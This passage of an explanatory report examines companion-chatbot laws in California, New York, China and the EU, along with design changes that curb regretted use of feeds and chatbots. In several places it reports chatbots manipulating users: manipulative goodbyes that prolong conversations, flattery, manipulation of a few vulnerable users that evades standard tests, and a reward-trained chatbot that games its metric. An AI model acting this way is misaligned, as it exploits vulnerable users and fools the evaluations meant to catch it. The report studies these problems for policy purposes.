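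The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) appears to have two weaknesses. It sets no delayed date for deleting SB 243's duties toward known minors, so those duties may lapse in January 2027, six months before the new ones begin. It also exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million from its independent audits until 2032, and this exemption probably covers most apps built specifically for companionship.

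New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires a suicide protocol, and the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires a notice telling users of any age that they aren't talking to a human. The notice appears at the start of a conversation, at most once a day, and every three hours as the conversation continues. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, a system is a companion only if it remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. The law therefore wouldn't cover a chatbot that never asked such questions, even if its users became very attached to it.

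New York's second law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars companies from offering minors twelve features, including flattery, claimed personal relationships and unprompted questions about the user's emotions. Companies must check users' ages before offering these features to anyone. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in its *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026) that state rules on digital services can affect companies nationwide.

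One of the twelve features directly concerns engagement. A chatbot may not produce replies that optimize engagement in ways that override its safety guardrails. A company can still train its chatbot for longer conversations if doing so doesn't override the guardrails, and it chooses many of those guardrails itself.

### China's ban on inducing dependence

China's rules go further because they cover adults. They took effect on July 15, 2026, and apply to services that imitate a person's character and provide ongoing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence, or design a service to replace real social contact or cause addiction. If a user shows signs of dependence, the company must remind them that they are talking to an AI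 and, after every two consecutive hours, tell them how long they have been talking. Companies may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors.

The company must also end the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. This rule would forbid the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found on five companion apps.

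These rules come closest to regulating what chatbots are trained to do, since knowingly training one to make users dependent would count as designing for dependence. But they exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions, so they may miss general-purpose chatbots that people use for companionship. Fines reach only about $30,000, though regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service. The article that bans inducing addiction also bans content that violates "socialist core values," so enforcing it extends the state's control over what people can discuss in private.

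In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, argues that US law lets users decide what relationship they want with a chatbot and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and regulates the chatbot's design. Xin compared China's draft rules with the first New York and California laws. Both states have since adopted design rules for minors, so the contrast now applies mainly to adults.

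| Rule | Whom it protects | What it requires or bans concerning engagement and dependence |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | All users, with extra duties toward known minors | Break reminders for known minors |
| Adam's Law (California, from July 2027) | Minors | Default time limits; measures against encouraging emotional reliance or frequent returns |
| New York's first companion law | All users | No limits |
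| New York's second law (from January 2027) | Minors | Ban on simulated relationships, flattery and engagement optimization that overrides guardrails |
| China's measures | All users, with extra duties toward minors and elderly people | Ban on inducing dependence or designing for addiction |

### Federal inquiries and Europe's harm threshold

Congress has left most regulation of companion chatbots to the states. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. A year later, Levy reported that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI.

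In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to provide information about their companion chatbots. The commission can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The orders don't restrict engagement, but the answers could show how the companies reward it, which outsiders can rarely learn from a chatbot's replies.

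The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the technique also leads the person to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The last condition will be hard to meet for most companions. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective manipulative goodbye kept people talking for about 80 seconds longer than a plain one. Even if it worked every night for a year, the user would lose about eight hours, which a court might not consider significant harm. The proposed Digital Fairness Act could cover such tactics more easily, because it would bar companies from manipulating a user's decision to keep using a service.

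### Do reminders help lonely users?

A notice that the chatbot is an AI helps people who would otherwise be deceived. It is less likely to prevent attachment, because people can become attached to a chatbot they know is artificial. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, attachment grew even though most participants didn't believe AI systems were conscious. When Setzer used Character.AI, it already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up.

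Reminders that a chatbot isn't a person could also hurt people who turn to it because they have nobody else, by making them feel more alone. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and a colleague made this argument in 2026, drawing on earlier research about people who use companion chatbots. They didn't run a trial, so their argument is a good reason to test the reminders but doesn't establish that the reminders do harm.

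Reminders three hours apart are unlikely to affect most people much in either direction. If the clock restarts with each conversation, someone who has six 40-minute conversations a day will spend four hours with a chatbot without reaching the three-hour mark. Even TikTok's 60-minute reminder barely reduced teenagers' use.

### Crisis protocols and limits on design

The need for crisis protocols is easier to establish. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. The company had also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, the kind a dependent user is most likely to have.

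Detectors of rare events also produce many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of users at risk and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 135 of the 150 at risk and about 1,000 others, so only about one flagged user in eight would be in danger. Showing someone a hotline number unnecessarily does little harm, but alerting a parent or an emergency contact, as Adam's Law and China's rules sometimes require, can reveal something the user had good reason to keep private. California will collect the number of referrals that companies make under SB 243, but that number doesn't measure whether anyone got help.

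Limits on design address dependence more directly, and some evidence supports them. Relationship-seeking chatbots increased attachment without improving people's health, so users might lose little if chatbots were less warm. But most of this evidence comes from adults, while the American limits protect only minors. A caring chatbot also relieves loneliness for a while, and a strict rule could take that relief away from a teenager with nobody else to talk to.

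The wording of these limits also matters. California requires reasonable measures against excessive flattery, while New York bans flattery outright. No company could be sure of fully complying with New York's ban, because even the least sycophantic model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested occasionally endorsed something it should have questioned. New York also forbids a chatbot to use what a minor told it about their health in an earlier session. Read literally, this rule would stop the chatbot from considering that a child had mentioned suicide the day before. Adam's Law avoids this problem because its default limit on memory exempts information needed for the child's safety.

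Most of these rules also regulate what a chatbot says but let the company choose what to train it for. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, some chatbots manipulated only a few vulnerable users, and standard tests missed them. A regulator who sampled ordinary conversations could miss such behavior too. Inspecting the reward used in training would help the regulator decide which users to examine and what to look for.

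## Which design changes reduce use that people regret?

Companies and users can change most designs without waiting for a law. A change can reduce regret by making the time people spend more worthwhile or by helping them stop sooner. Companies often have a reason to keep changes that make the time more worthwhile, because satisfied users come back. Changes that help people stop usually reduce revenue, so they are less likely to last without outside pressure.

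### Changing what the feed optimizes

A company could show posts in roughly chronological order instead of ranking them by predicted engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reviews what platforms have learned from this and other alternatives. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a nearly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. Few companies would accept such a loss, and many users might not welcome the change, since people in the audit by Milli and colleagues slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall.

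Platforms more often add other signals to their engagement predictions than drop those predictions. Some add quality scores that are the same for every viewer, such as a penalty for clickbait. Others predict how people would answer a survey about a post. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its survey predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained only about 4 percent of the variation in those answers.

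*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou tried to improve its recommendations by asking viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appeared on about 0.5 percent of views, and fewer than 2 percent of those prompts got a click. Because that is less than one answer per 10,000 views, the researchers trained a separate part of the model on the answers so that the far more plentiful data on clicks and watch time would not outweigh them. In a seven-day test in two settings, satisfied answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 percent, and watch time rose by 0.6 and 0.5 percent. Kuaishou therefore has good reason to keep the change, but it increased viewing rather than reducing it.

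Ratings of single videos can also miss regret about a whole session, which some platforms ask about when the user next opens the app.

Most ranking changes have little effect on people's broader judgments. Cunningham and colleagues report that effects on outcomes such as well-being are typically below 0.05 standard deviations (SD) after one to six months. An experiment needs roughly 16/d² people in each group to reliably detect a difference of d SD, which means 6,400 people for an effect of 0.05 SD and 40,000 for 0.02 SD. A large platform can survey that many people, but a clear change in watch time may still influence its managers more than a barely detectable change in regret.

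In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want software to represent why people value things. It could then distinguish a wish for connection from compulsive scrolling, even when both lead to the same choices. They acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical.

Outside researchers have tested other objectives on live platforms. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people installed a browser extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some got one of five alternative rankings, which, for example, favored compassionate posts or added news from credible sources. On average, these rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Hostility between supporters of the two parties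 fell by 0.027 standard deviations.

These changes in use are small enough that a company could probably afford them. But people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, and their well-being didn't change. The decline came mainly from two rankings, one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Both may have displaced posts people valued. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

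The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes another experiment, whose researchers expect platforms to resist algorithms that threaten their business model and suggest that regulation may be necessary.

### Why a company might accept less use today

A company may accept less use now if the change makes people less likely to leave. Suppose that people spend an average of 60 minutes a day on an app and 5 percent of them leave each month. A new ranking reduces daily use to 57 minutes but also reduces the share who leave to 4 percent. After t months, average daily use per original user is:

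old ranking = 60 × 0.95^t

new ranking = 57 × 0.96^t

The new ranking overtakes the old one after about five months and makes up its earlier losses after about a year. A two-week experiment would show little except a 5 percent loss.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected several real cases in which the early result was misleading.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
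|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality signals for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity down after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent down | Time spent up after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | More effort spent refining searches | Fewer return visits |

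These reversals are exceptions. The published examples probably exaggerate how common they are, because reversals are more interesting to write about. Most of the industry experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought them rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months 95 percent of the time. Two months may be too short to reveal a slow reversal like the one in Facebook's notification test. Even so, most changes that reduce use will probably keep reducing it over a longer test.

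### Notifications, autoplay and pauses

Axios' *How to stop the social media notifications you didn't ask for* (2024) reported that notifications had increased on nearly every major social media app since the previous July. Companies can often send fewer without losing engagement. If Instagram notifies the people most likely to tap, many of them would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes a model that instead estimates how much difference each notification makes. Using it, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. The model spares people interruptions but keeps the notifications that do the most to bring them back.

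Turning off autoplay has a clearer effect on use. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), a trial with 76 people, found that those who turned it off watched 21 fewer minutes a day. Their sessions were 17 minutes shorter, although the gap between episodes grew by only about 24 seconds. That may be long enough to decide whether to watch another. A subscription service can afford this drop in viewing more easily than one that sells advertising by the view, as long as people who watch less don't cancel.

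An app called one sec interrupts people when they open apps they have chosen to restrict. It makes them wait briefly, asks whether they want to continue and lets them back out. In a six-week trial with 280 users, people backed out 36 percent of the time. They also tried to open the apps less often as the trial went on, and TIME put the overall reduction at 57 percent. These people had installed one sec to cut down on mindless use, so a pause might do less for people who hadn't asked for it. One of the researchers, Frederik Riedel, developed the app.

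Haliburton, Grüning and Riedel followed users of one sec, an app that adds a pause before other apps open, for an average of 13.4 weeks and found that the pauses continued to reduce attempts to open apps. Users sometimes took breaks from the pauses, but they recovered quickly from any overuse once they resumed using them.

Another app, Wellspent, lets people set their own limits and interrupts them with a full-screen reminder. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* reports that the app reduced social media use by about 29 minutes a day, slightly more than the self-set limits did in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. But *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, which covers the same trial, found no significant improvement in problematic social media use or in people's confidence that they could control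 their use.

The evidence for gentler measures is weaker. *A cross-over feasibility trial of smartphone grayscale mode in medical students* found that screen time fell modestly when students removed the color from their screens. Some switched to other activities, and some needed color for maps and study apps. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested the iPhone's built-in prompts on only 17 people for a week, and old habits began to return after a few days. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse* found that only five of the 32 studies it reviewed had used friction.

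Some designs help people do what they came for without limiting their time. *SwitchTube* (2026) tested a replacement for YouTube's mobile app with 46 people who typically spent 87 minutes a day in the original. The replacement's Explore mode showed recommendations, while Focus mode started with a search box. Participants used each mode for a week, then switched freely between them for a third week. They felt more in control and more satisfied when they could switch, though that week always came last, after they had practiced with both modes.

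Third-party apps such as one sec don't need a social media company's approval, and their makers can profit by helping people use other apps less. But the apps depend on Apple and Google to let one app interrupt another.

### Defaults and options

Companies can offer optional settings without losing much engagement, because few people use them. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that, apart from following accounts, only a few percent of people use the controls that affect ranking. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making its controls easier to find or prompting people to use them.

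Defaults affect many more people than opt-in settings do. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to opt in. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35 percent left them hidden, almost 50 times as many. The other 65 percent turned them back on, so the default did not stop people who liked the counts from seeing them.

Changing a default doesn't guarantee a large benefit, however. An internal Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 percent and had no effect on general well-being. A company considering such a change must therefore weigh a visible loss of engagement against a benefit it may struggle to measure. Meta did not agree to hide like counts for teenagers by default until its settlement with the states.

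### Letting users steer

Language models could let people describe the feed they want instead of searching for a setting. Some of the experts Cunningham and colleagues consulted thought this would help because people's wishes are too varied for a fixed menu. But people who rarely press a "not interested" button may be even less willing to write a sentence.

In February 2026, Meta's Threads began letting people request changes to their feeds by addressing a public post to "Dear Algo." Each request lasts three days. Meta has a commercial reason to grant a request for more basketball, because the user will probably watch it, but much less reason to grant one like "Stop showing me videos after 10 p.m."

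People could also choose another organization to rank the posts they see. Bluesky already lets users pick feeds that other people have built. The browser extension in Stray and colleagues' experiment showed that outsiders can rerank posts even on platforms that don't offer this choice, at least on desktop computers. It worked mostly with the top 30 to 50 items that the platform had selected, though some versions added their own. A large platform has little reason to allow this on phones, because outside software might rank posts to shorten sessions.

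Users can sometimes retrain a recommender by acting together. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) model a recommender that compresses everyone's tastes into a few broad patterns. A small group's tastes may not register, so the software shows its members whatever is popular. Other users can help by engaging with that group's favorite items more than they otherwise would. They have to do it enough for the group's tastes to register, but not so much that the software treats them as members of the group.

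Fedorova and colleagues simulated this with data from Goodreads, a site for readers. In the simulation, 80 percent of the users who mainly read the most popular books promoted ten obscure ones. Recommendations improved for readers with unusual tastes, and overall accuracy hardly changed. In a separate survey, 32 of 100 people said they had deliberately tried to influence other people's feeds.

A platform that wants engagement would have little reason to stop such a campaign, because the campaign adds engagement. It could help people find things they like, but it wouldn't make the feed easier to leave.

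### What chatbot companies say they optimize

OpenAI said in an August 2025 post that it doesn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. *The New York Times* reported that November that the head of ChatGPT had set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI can keep its promise not to maximize time while still pursuing return visits, so the promise offers limited protection against use people regret.

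Anthropic writes in its published principles for Claude that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. We return to such a person because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. This is closer to a standard based on what people want on reflection, but it is harder for anyone outside the company to check.

Advertising gives a company more reason to prolong conversations. Suppose that each reply costs 0.2 cents to generate. For a customer who pays a flat monthly fee, another 1,000 replies cost the company $2 and bring in nothing unless they make her more likely to renew. If ads earn 0.5 cents per reply, the same 1,000 replies earn a profit of $3. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and said that it would still not optimize for time spent. Anthropic said the same month that it would keep Claude free of ads,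 partly because ads would give it a reason to maximize engagement. It did not rule out changing its mind.

### Testing chatbots for dependence

ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions since August 2025, but users can continue anyway. TikTok's reminder did little to reduce use, so a company could probably keep such prompts without people using its product much less.

Changing the replies themselves could matter more. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. The company reported that an updated GPT-5 responded as intended in 97 percent of difficult test conversations about reliance, compared with 50 percent for the previous version. The company wrote the standard and used automated graders, so the result shows improvement by OpenAI's own definition.

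Outside researchers have also built tests, such as DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025. It uses 660 prompts to check for manipulative behavior, including attempts to befriend users to keep them. Such tests make it easier to compare companies, but they mostly cover short exchanges. In Kirk and colleagues' trials, attachment grew over a month, and in Williams and colleagues' simulations, chatbots manipulated a small minority of users while passing standard tests. A better test would follow simulated users over many conversations and include some who are unusually vulnerable.

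Little AI safety research has addressed this problem. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. More than 2,000 were about AI safety, but only ten were about harm to thinking or mental health, and only two were about addiction. The search could have missed papers that used other words, such as "companionship," and it didn't cover psychology journals, which often publish work on dependence. But the imbalance is so large that these gaps are unlikely to explain all of it.

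Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect. Toxic text is easy to identify in a single reply, while dependence may appear only over many conversations. Companies also have to follow laws on some other harms, and they gain customers' trust by making fewer factual errors. Reducing dependence, however, may lead customers to use their products less.

Chalkidis and Søgaard propose, among other changes, training chatbots to recognize excessive reliance and suggest that the user stop. A developer could reward this alongside helpfulness and safety, but that reward would be a proxy too. The chatbot that Meta trained to earn hearts learned to say "bye" too often, and one trained to encourage disengagement might dismiss people who still needed help. Chalkidis and Søgaard also suggest that chatbots ask more questions and give fewer finished answers, so that people keep using their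 own judgment. They expect this to reduce reliance partly because it takes users more effort, but nobody has shown that it would.

Chalkidis and Søgaard doubt that suggestions alone would help people who are already dependent, so they also propose enforced limits. Anthropic already lets some Claude models end abusive conversations, partly out of concern for the models' welfare, and Chalkidis and Søgaard object that users have no comparable protection. Free chatbot plans also cut people off for several hours once they have used their allowance, but companies do this to control costs. A limit designed for users' well-being would need to apply to paying customers too. On a flat-rate plan, a company might save money by limiting its heaviest users, but it would risk losing them to a competitor without such limits.
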